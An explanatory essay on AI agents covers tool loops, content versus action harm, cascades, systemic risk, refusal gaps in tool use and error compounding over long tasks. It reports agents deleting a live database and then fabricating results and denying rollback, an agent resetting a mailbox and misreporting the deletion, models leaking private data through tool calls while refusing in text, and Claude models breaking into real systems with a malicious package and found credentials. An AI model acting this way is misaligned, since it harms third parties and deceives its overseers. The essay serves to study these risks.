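# Why AI agents shift risk from harmful content to autonomous action, and how cascading failures are analysed

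## What AI agents are and what systemic risk means

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the result. A language model by itself, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only produces text and other content, so its mistakes usually affect the world only if a person acts on them. An agent can delete files, send money or enter another organisation's systems before anyone has read what the model wrote. Researchers and policymakers have therefore begun to ask whether agents change the kind of risk that AI poses. They are largely concerned with cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others in further software, companies or sectors of the economy.

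### The loop of plan, act and observe

In its classical sense, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes, "agent" covers anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it, including a self-driving car or a chess engine. The word is now mostly used for systems in which a model chooses its own actions and their order. If a programmer has fixed the order in advance, the system is a workflow, even if it calls a language model at every step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, makes the same distinction and does not count a system as an agent unless it has a loop in which the model chooses what to do next. The study adds that a verb such as "plans" describes a pattern in the system's outputs and does not imply human-like understanding.

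Suppose a bakery uses an agent for its bills, and the bookkeeper types a request to pay this morning's invoice from the flour mill. The harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and turns model outputs into actions, runs first. It assembles the context, all the text the model will work from: the bakery's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and a description of each available tool. The tools are ordinary programs. One reads the mailbox, another searches the accounting records, and a third sends instructions to the bank.

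The model takes this text as input and generates more text, including a tool call, which is a structured command that software executes. Here, the command is to open the email from the mill. The model then stops generating while the harness checks that the bakery's permissions allow the call, opens the email and adds the invoice to the end of the context. The model resumes generating from the longer text. *Memorix* (2026) describes this cycle.

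On the second pass, the model produces a call to look up the purchase order. The order is for €4,000, but the invoice is for €4,200. A workflow would handle this mismatch however its programmer had specified. The agent's model may instead produce a call to search the mailbox, a step nobody wrote in advance, where there is a note from the mill about a €200 delivery surcharge. This flexibility makes agents useful, but it also makes their behaviour hard to list beforehand. On the fourth pass, the model outputs a payment call with an amount and an account number, the harness passes it to the bank's software, and the money leaves the account. The bank's confirmation goes into the context, the model writes a closing message to the bookkeeper, and the loop ends.

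The harness determines whether anyone sees the payment before it goes out. It can hold certain calls for approval, such as every payment above €5,000. Under that rule, the mill's invoice goes through without anyone seeing it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists other parts a harness may have, including a verifier that checks whether the task is really done, an auditable record of what happened, and ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to the model. The bakery could use such code to compare the account number on the invoice with the one on file. Not every harness includes these parts, so two agents with the same model can differ considerably in what they let through.

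The remaining piece is memory. The model does not change from one invoice to the next, so an agent remembers only through stored text that returns to its context. *Memorix* distinguishes several ways that text enters the context. The software loads a rule file ("pay only approved suppliers") in full before the loop starts. Ordinary files enter only when the agent opens them with a tool. Some systems also search a store of old notes for passages similar to the current task. A wrong account number that one run saves in a note can therefore re-enter the context when the agent handles next month's invoice.

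### The deployment chain

Several organisations had a part in that payment. The deployment chain is everyone and everything between the model and the outcome, beginning with the developer that trained the model. The harness may come from another company or from the same developer. Anthropic, for example, supplies both its Claude models and Claude Code, a harness for programming work. The tool suppliers are next in the chain, and here they are the email provider, the maker of the accounting software and the bank. The bakery is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the bookkeeper is the user. The chain ends with people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as the mill's owner waiting for the money, or a stranger whose account receives it by mistake.

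No one in this chain sees all of it. The developer knows how it trained the model but not that the bakery lets payments under €5,000 go through without anyone looking at them, and the bakery knows its own limit but very little about the training. A deployer can also buy most of the chain as a package, which leaves it seeing even less. Reid and colleagues describe a growing trade of agent suppliers, with products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents, which let an organisation take on an agent without having its own technical staff.

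*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines some of these roles. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its authority, and a "downstream provider" builds a model, often someone else's, into a system. However, Mohanty (2026) finds no settled way to divide liability among these parties, in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that draws on interviews with AI companies and researchers.

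If the mill also has an agent, which sends invoices and answers queries about them, the two agents' outputs affect each other and the two form a multi-agent system, although neither company set out to build one. Reid and colleagues caution that an organisation may believe it governs every agent in a system when a customer or supplier has added one without telling it. They sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share, from control by a single organisation to no common governance.

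### Content harm and action harm

Content harm occurs when a person reads, believes or uses what a model has generated. Action harm is done directly by an operation an agent executes, such as a deletion, a payment or an intrusion. If a chatbot gives a bookkeeper a wrong account number and the bookkeeper types it into the bank's website, the result is content harm, because it depended on the bookkeeper using the number. An agent that sends the payment to the wrong account itself causes action harm, without anyone having to rely on what it generated.

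The distinction follows Mohanty's contrast between systems that directly change their environment and systems that only generate outputs for humans to act on. In a clear case of action harm, an executive told Mohanty, agents had mistakenly deleted an entire production codebase, the working software of a live service.

An agent can cause both content harm and action harm in one run. If it emails a customer a false statement about a refund, it has executed an operation, but this is content harm because the harm comes from the customer believing the message. If the agent also cancels the refund, the cancellation is action harm. Content harm remains a risk with agents. Mohanty expects familiar AI risks, including fraud and discrimination, to carry over to agents and in some cases to grow.

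### Cascade, common-cause failure and contagion

A single fault can end in many failures by quite different routes, and the differences decide what would have stopped it.

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes further failures. Suppose the bakery's agent reads €4,200 as €42,000 and pays that amount. This empties the account, and the bank rejects that evening's wage payments. The next morning two drivers stay at home, so the shops have no bread. Only the first of these failures involved AI. Each failure caused the next, so an intervention at any point, such as an overdraft, would have prevented the later ones.

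In a common-cause failure, several things fail at once from one shared source, without one causing the next. For example, the developer might release an updated model that misreads the decimal comma on European invoices, causing 400 companies whose agents run on it to overpay their suppliers on the same morning. Each company's error comes directly from the update, though from outside the errors may appear to spread. Withdrawing the update would help all the companies, but cutting the connections between them would not help any. According to Reid and colleagues, agents are more uniform in this respect than any workforce of independently minded people, because an organisation can start many copies of an agent from one specification, and any flaw in the specification is then in every copy.

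Contagion occurs when one agent adopts an error or unsafe behaviour from another. Suppose a fraudster's email persuades the bakery's agent that the mill has a new bank account, and the agent enters the number, marked as verified, in a supplier list that a dozen bakeries share. The other bakeries' agents copy the number into records that still more agents consult. Contagion is a special case of a cascade, in which the error or behaviour stays the same as it spreads and each agent that adopts it becomes a new source. In the overpayment example, by contrast, the failure changed form, from a wrong figure to missing wages and then to missing bread.

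The same failure can arise from a common cause or from contagion. Reid and colleagues describe two pathways to "false consensus", where several agents agree on a wrong answer. The agents may share a model and so make the same mistake independently, which is a common-cause failure. Or they may defer to one another in discussion until they all accept a wrong answer, which is contagion. Using a variety of models addresses the first, and remedies for the second include hiding the agents' answers from each other until all have given one. The two can also compound, because agents with the same blind spots are less likely to catch an error that one of them passes to the next.

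### Systemic risk

Systemic risk ordinarily means the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one of its parts. The term is most familiar from banking. If one bank fails and its customers move their accounts elsewhere, the banking system still works. The system has failed when banks no longer trust one another enough to lend, and healthy companies cannot pay their staff. Even a very large loss is not systemic if it stays inside one firm. The bakery's bad week was a cascade, but it was not systemic. Four hundred simultaneous overpayments would become systemic only if they were enough to stop payments from working for everybody else. Cascades, common-cause failures and contagion are all ways a fault might reach that scale, though most faults will not.

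The EU AI Act defines systemic risk, for its own legal purposes, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A European Commission question-and-answer document describes these as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact.

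In practice, classification starts with the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The Act does not define "AI agent", but the Commission holds that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for a designation.

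So the legal label applies to a single model, while systemic risk in the ordinary sense is a property of an arrangement of models, tools and institutions. Most banks in a small country could run their payment agents on the same model, one well under the threshold. If it failed, payments there might halt, but the model would still lack the label unless the Commission had designated it. A model above the threshold can carry the label before anyone has built an agent on it.

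### Agents in use in late 2026

How much this matters depends partly on how many agents are in use. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In a November survey by Genpact, a business-services company, 79% of respondents reported agents in production, but only 20% said their organisations used agents broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026).

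Both surveys probably overstate how common agents are across the economy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey, found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share using agents cannot have been higher.

Agents' work is also spread unevenly across fields. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, according to a company study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. One reason, according to Reid and colleagues, is that a program can check code automatically, so errors surface quickly and developers can train models on the results, whereas a legal opinion needs a qualified lawyer to judge it. The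 length of the tasks that agents can complete has been growing fast, especially in software.

In mid-2026, companies were using agents cautiously, according to consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. They mostly ran agents for internal work that staff or software could check, or limited customer-facing agents to narrow, tightly controlled tasks. Outside programming, they rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. Consumers, however, can run open-ended personal agents such as OpenClaw without a risk department's approval, and these agents had begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

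## What changes when a model's output is carried out as an action

In *The Law of Stop*, a law article about halting AI systems, Perez (2026) argues that agents change the kind of risk AI poses, moving it from information to operations and the physical world. In Perez's example, a chatbot that invents a fact misinforms its user, whereas an agent that gets a file path wrong deletes the wrong file. The concern predates today's agents, and Perez takes definitions from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Alan Chan and colleagues.

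Mohanty traces the difference to five features of agents. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent infers goals and pursues them without asking. Tool use gives it access to data and other software. Multi-step action lets it carry out a long sequence of steps, in some products for weeks. Influence is the power to change its surroundings directly, and one researcher Mohanty cites considers this the main determinant of an agent's risk. Adaptability comes from memory that persists between sessions.

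The argument that agents shift risk from content to action depends on four premises, each true of only some agents: that no human checks an output before it takes effect, that the effects can be irreversible, that they happen at machine speed, and that the damage an error does depends on the agent's permissions. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rely on several of these in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of the field, when they write that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but the same error in a bank account or a clinic may be hard to reverse, and the agent may repeat it before anyone notices.

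### Why filtering the text does not settle safety

Developers make chatbots safer largely by training them to refuse harmful requests and by filtering what they write. Both methods apply to text. Suppose the model in the bakery's agent generates a command to delete every invoice from before June. On a practice copy of the accounts, the command does no harm. On the live accounts, the bookkeeper spends an afternoon restoring the invoices if there is a backup, and the bakery loses its tax records if there isn't. The command is the same in each case, so a filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish between them.

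Text can also become more dangerous after it passes a filter. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own stored notes and tools, observes that the same content may be harmless while it passes through an agent's context, unsafe once the agent saves it to memory, and a critical risk once it is part of a reusable skill with tools attached.

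Some damaging requests contain nothing for a filter to catch. Mohanty gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent may delete every email that fits either.

### The same request as text and as a tool call

Several experiments in 2026 found that refusal training transfers poorly to actions. A model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may still do it.

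In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks under different conditions. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public test set that pairs each task with the software functions needed to carry it out. In the baseline, the models had no tools and answered in words. Adding a system prompt that encouraged tool use, without supplying any tools, made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to answer in words. Telling them to execute the task lowered refusals further.

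| Model | Refusals with no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to execute the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because a second model judged the text answers, while a program searched for the harmful call in the tool conditions. When tools were present, a signal that the request was harmful remained easy to detect in the models' internal activity, but it had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports a similar drop in refusals for one model given identical requests, from 58% in a chatbot format to 3% in an agent format.

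*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open-weight models handled the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. The 384 requests, written for the study, covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and each had one chat version and two tool versions. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one that left a required approval field empty. With tools and ordinary prompting, models made an unsafe call on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. Some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from phrasing, since only the tool versions named the tools.

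A model can refuse a request in its reply and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time harmful requests and mock tools, then scored both the final reply and the tool calls. In one run, the model cited data protection rules in its reply while its tool calls queried and exported clinical data. All six models produced such contradictions, 219 in total, even when the system prompt told them to check that every call was authorised. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

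The measure is a little harsh because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, so a model that opened a file, saw what it contained and then declined to pass it on counts as a failure. But some runs were clear failures. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply in place of a social security number but put the real number in the tool call, where a filter on the reply would have missed it.

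A model can also score well in these tests because it makes few tool calls. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, far ahead of the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Command R 7B, the best performer in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

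The effect is sometimes modest. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that, in models that take images as well as text, tool use raised the share of harmful requests that were not refused by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. More training in written refusals does not reliably fix this. In a small pilot described in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), such training reduced harmful tool calls in some models, but Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for benign requests too.

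All of these experiments found a gap in the same direction, although its size depends heavily on the model and the prompt. The experiments that counted tool calls measured what a model attempted. How much harm an attempt does depends on the system around the model, and agents with working tools provide better evidence of that harm.

### Whether a person stands between output and effect

The bakery's harness could hold every payment for approval or none, so whether a person is present depends on how the deployer sets up the agent. Even when a person is present, it may be the wrong one. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on OpenClaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks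 trying to break the agents.

In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash eventually offered to reset the entire mail account, and did so after asking for and receiving confirmation. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Ash had reported that the message was gone, but it was still on the email provider's server.

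A human approved that action twice, but that person had no authority over the account, and the software did not check this. Perez points to another case from the study, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's.

Requests that looked routine also succeeded. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a social security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's mailbox, but when asked for the contents of the emails, it sent the number along with bank details. Another agent, Ash, gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine of them.

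Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure how often agents fail, and their results cannot be used to estimate it, because they invited people to find weaknesses and gave the agents far more access than a cautious company would. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get help with forging emails. The agents also had limited independence, because people started most of their actions and scheduled tasks often did not run. The study is still good evidence that an approval step fails if it does not establish who is approving.

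### Whether the damage can be undone

The best-known deletion by an agent turned out to be reversible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing in the working system was supposed to change. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, but the instruction was only text in its context, and the harness did not enforce it.

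According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, the agent then fabricated test results and said that a rollback, which returns the application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. But Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already said that a rollback covered database changes.

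The deletion was an action harm that, on its own, the platform could repair in full. A false statement nearly made the deletion permanent, but it would have done so only if Lemkin had believed it.

A backup can often reverse a deletion, the usual example of an irreversible action. Disclosure is harder to repair, because nobody can make a recipient unsee a social security number. Syed and colleagues reserve their highest risk tier for irreversible harm, in fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. They class code deployment and managing financial accounts as serious but recoverable. But recovery requires preparation, and Perez notes that many agents in use still lack rollback or a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains their mistakes.

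### Speed, permissions and the tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model attacks a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As a result, commands that would have been legitimate in the simulation were intrusions into real systems.

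Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for its fictional target to download it. It spent much of the run trying to get the email address it needed to register, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After roughly 1,400 actions it published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One of these companies leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

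In these four incidents, the fact that nobody was watching mattered more than the speed of any step. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the damage was already done. The preparation had taken far longer. The seven runs involved each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to intervene.

The incidents also show that a model's own account may reveal little. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the run one at a time, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of incoming evidence as real. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan,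 it now acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but how often it went ahead hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model attacked neighbouring systems after its practice machine shut down. It stopped when it came across a real company's name, but did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems when it could not abort its task.

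Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) first treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure. The company now describes the models' conduct as misaligned, meaning that they reasoned in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly, but it has found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The tests also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of its public products. However, this kind of failure does not require a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

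The incidents suggest that an agent's permissions affect how much damage it can do but don't reliably limit it. Wide permissions made matters worse at Replit, where the agent could change the live database directly. One of the company's fixes, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, was to separate databases. But Mythos 5 used credentials it found along the way to get into a database that nobody had given it permission to enter, and OpenAI's agents also broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems that summer. Mohanty describes a milder workaround, in which an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation.

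Permissions limit damage only as far as software outside the model enforces them. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on such enforcement under a neutral prompt, the share of runs in which private data leaked into a reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, though the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. An instruction in the context is a much weaker safeguard. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

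### Objections, and the version of the claim that survives

The most serious objection is that content already does grave harm, so the evidence so far does not support any claim that actions are worse than words. Perez, who argues that risk is migrating from content to action, concedes that content does such harm and cites a series of wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT, among them *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. If the allegations in these suits are correct, conversation alone contributed to people's deaths, which is worse than anything in the Replit case, *Agents of Chaos* or Anthropic's four incidents. False material from influence campaigns can also reach a large public and damage trust without access to any database, and Mohanty expects AI-generated content to outnumber other media soon.

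Another objection is that persuasion is itself a form of action. A message that persuades a bookkeeper to pay a fraudster moves the money just as a payment call does. Persuasion can also work on software. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. If nobody exercises independent judgement between the output and its effect, persuading differs little from acting. A vulnerable person late at night, or a manager who approves everything, may be hardly more of a safeguard than a harness that approves every call.

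This objection narrows the distinction between content harm and action harm but does not eliminate it. The bookkeeper can telephone the mill before paying, while a bank's software would normally process a valid payment command from an agent without further confirmation. The distinction depends on how much independent checking lies between the output and its effect, and connecting a model to tools usually removes some of that checking.

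A reader can accept everything said about actions and still deny that the risk has shifted. Mohanty's view is that agents amplify familiar risks without replacing them, and the incidents fit that view better than they fit a move from harmful content to harmful action. The Replit agent deleted data and then generated false statements about it. Jarvis's disclosure began with an executed operation, but the harm came from what a recipient could read. A sceptic can add that badly written scripts were deleting the wrong files long before language models existed, and that the remedies are just as old: backups, separate test systems and narrow permissions. Perez agrees that the program running a model is conventional software and that conventional measures, such as revoking a password, can stop it. But the older scripts had no component that chooses its own next command and looks for another route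 when one is closed.

Giving a model the ability to act changes where safety has to be established. Much of a chatbot's danger can be judged from what it writes and who is reading. For an agent, the same output may be harmless or disastrous depending on its tools, its permissions and the recovery arrangements around it, and a model that refuses in conversation may still make the tool call. A good refusal record in chat is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, and a deployer that connects the same model to new tools has, for safety purposes, a different system. It is still too strong to say that AI risk has moved from content to action. It is also too strong to say that agents' actions are by nature unsupervised, instant and irreversible, because those traits result from how people set agents up.

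## How an agent's risk changes as it runs

Agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. In use, though, the bakery's agent may handle one invoice in a run or three hundred. Its context fills up with its own earlier outputs, its notes carry over from month to month, and some agents write new tools for themselves. These changes affect how likely the next step is to go wrong, or how many steps there are where an error could occur. A test before release therefore describes the agent as it starts out, and may describe it poorly later.

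### How small errors add up

If each step of a run fails with probability p, independently of the other steps, the probability that a run of n steps has no errors is (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong will complete a 100-step run without error only about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If checks catch and correct nine in ten errors before the next step, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1%, and about 90% of runs have none.

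An industry leader interviewed by Mohanty offered a simpler rule for the harm from a chain of actions: "the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps". With checks, the rule gives 0.001 × 100, or 10%, which is close to the true figure of 9.5%. Without checks it gives 100%, although more than a third of runs have no error, and for a run of 200 steps it gives 200%, which cannot be a probability. The product is the average number of errors per run, so a run with three errors counts three times even though only one run has failed. When the product is small, few runs have more than one error and the rule works well. When it is large, the rule gives only an upper limit on the chance of failure.

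The formula also shows how long a run an agent can manage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(1 − p). For a 50% chance of success, an agent with a 1% error rate can manage about 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate about 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows runs ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. This doesn't necessarily make the deployer safer, because a bakery that responds by giving its agent ten times as many steps has the same chance of a spoiled run as before, with more work at stake in each.

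The calculation assumes that any error ruins the run and that the agent never repairs its mistakes. Real agents repair some mistakes, and many errors are harmless, so the calculation can be too pessimistic. But if one error makes the next more likely, testing single steps makes a long run look more reliable than it is.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

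To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models lost some accuracy even when the whole history was correct, which the researchers attributed to the length of the context. The largest models mostly avoided that loss. But every one of them did worse as the number of errors in the history increased, and greater size did not help. This may be because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

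Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before answering, did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy remained stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This form of compounding is therefore probably less dangerous for agents built on current reasoning models.

Agents may still copy their own mistakes in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern. In one failed run, an agent kept rewording a shopping search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are rough, since an agent that copies its own mistakes can look much like one that is simply stuck.

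### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produces the best-known figures on long tasks. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in METR's data as of October 2026, and horizons had doubled roughly every 129 days since 2023.

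Newer models are too capable for the test to measure fully. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, although it thought the model was unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise say in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly difficult to measure.

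The published horizons are also approximate. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

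A 50% chance of success is rarely good enough for a deployer. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, and that the data were too limited to give confident figures for 95%. A bakery would want its payments to be right far more than 95% of the time, so it would have to extrapolate the horizon at that reliability from a curve.

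### Whether the danger rises or falls during a task

The extrapolation depends on the hazard rate, the chance that an agent which has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard rate fits METR's data well. If the rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. On this model, the 80% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time) is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

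Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall over time. For every model, the best fit had a falling hazard, as if an agent that had survived the first hour were less likely to fail in the second. The hazard fell even more steeply for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the constant-hazard model.

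Estimates of the length of task an agent can complete at high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. A Weibull curve with the typical shape Ord quotes implies less than a minute. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

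Inferring a falling hazard from such data has a deeper problem, because the longer tasks are different tasks from the shorter ones. Suppose that an agent has a constant 50% chance of failure per hour on half of the tasks of each length, and a constant 10% chance on the other half. Average success is then 70% for one-hour tasks, 53% for two-hour tasks and 43% for three-hour tasks. If these figures are read as a single curve, the agent's chance of failure appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third. This apparent improvement comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

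Zhao also ran an experiment that compared short and long runs on the same steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got the shared steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs and 573 of the 800 long ones. The same kind of drop appeared in three further experiments, including one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens, or word fragments.

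The experiments used two fairly small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the finding means that good results on short tasks can overstate how well a model will perform the same steps in a long one. In all the experiments, errors also built up faster in the second half of the run for at least some of the chains. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data found no evidence of a falling hazard and some sign of a rising one in leading models. However, that result assumes that early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, which the experiments contradicted. A deployer has no good reason to think that an agent has become safer because it has run for six hours without trouble.

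### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently and end up doing something other than its assigned task. Syed and colleagues list this drift over long runs as one of the ways agents fail. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which training gives the agent the wrong aim. Their example of misgeneralisation is an agent that sends spam to get as many email replies as possible.

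An agent can drift during a run for mundane reasons. The bookkeeper's request appears once, near the start of the context, followed by more and more tool outputs and plans. When a session becomes too long for the model, the harness may compress it, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENTWARD*, a proposed security design for agents. If the summary leaves out the rule to pay only approved suppliers, the agent continues without that rule.

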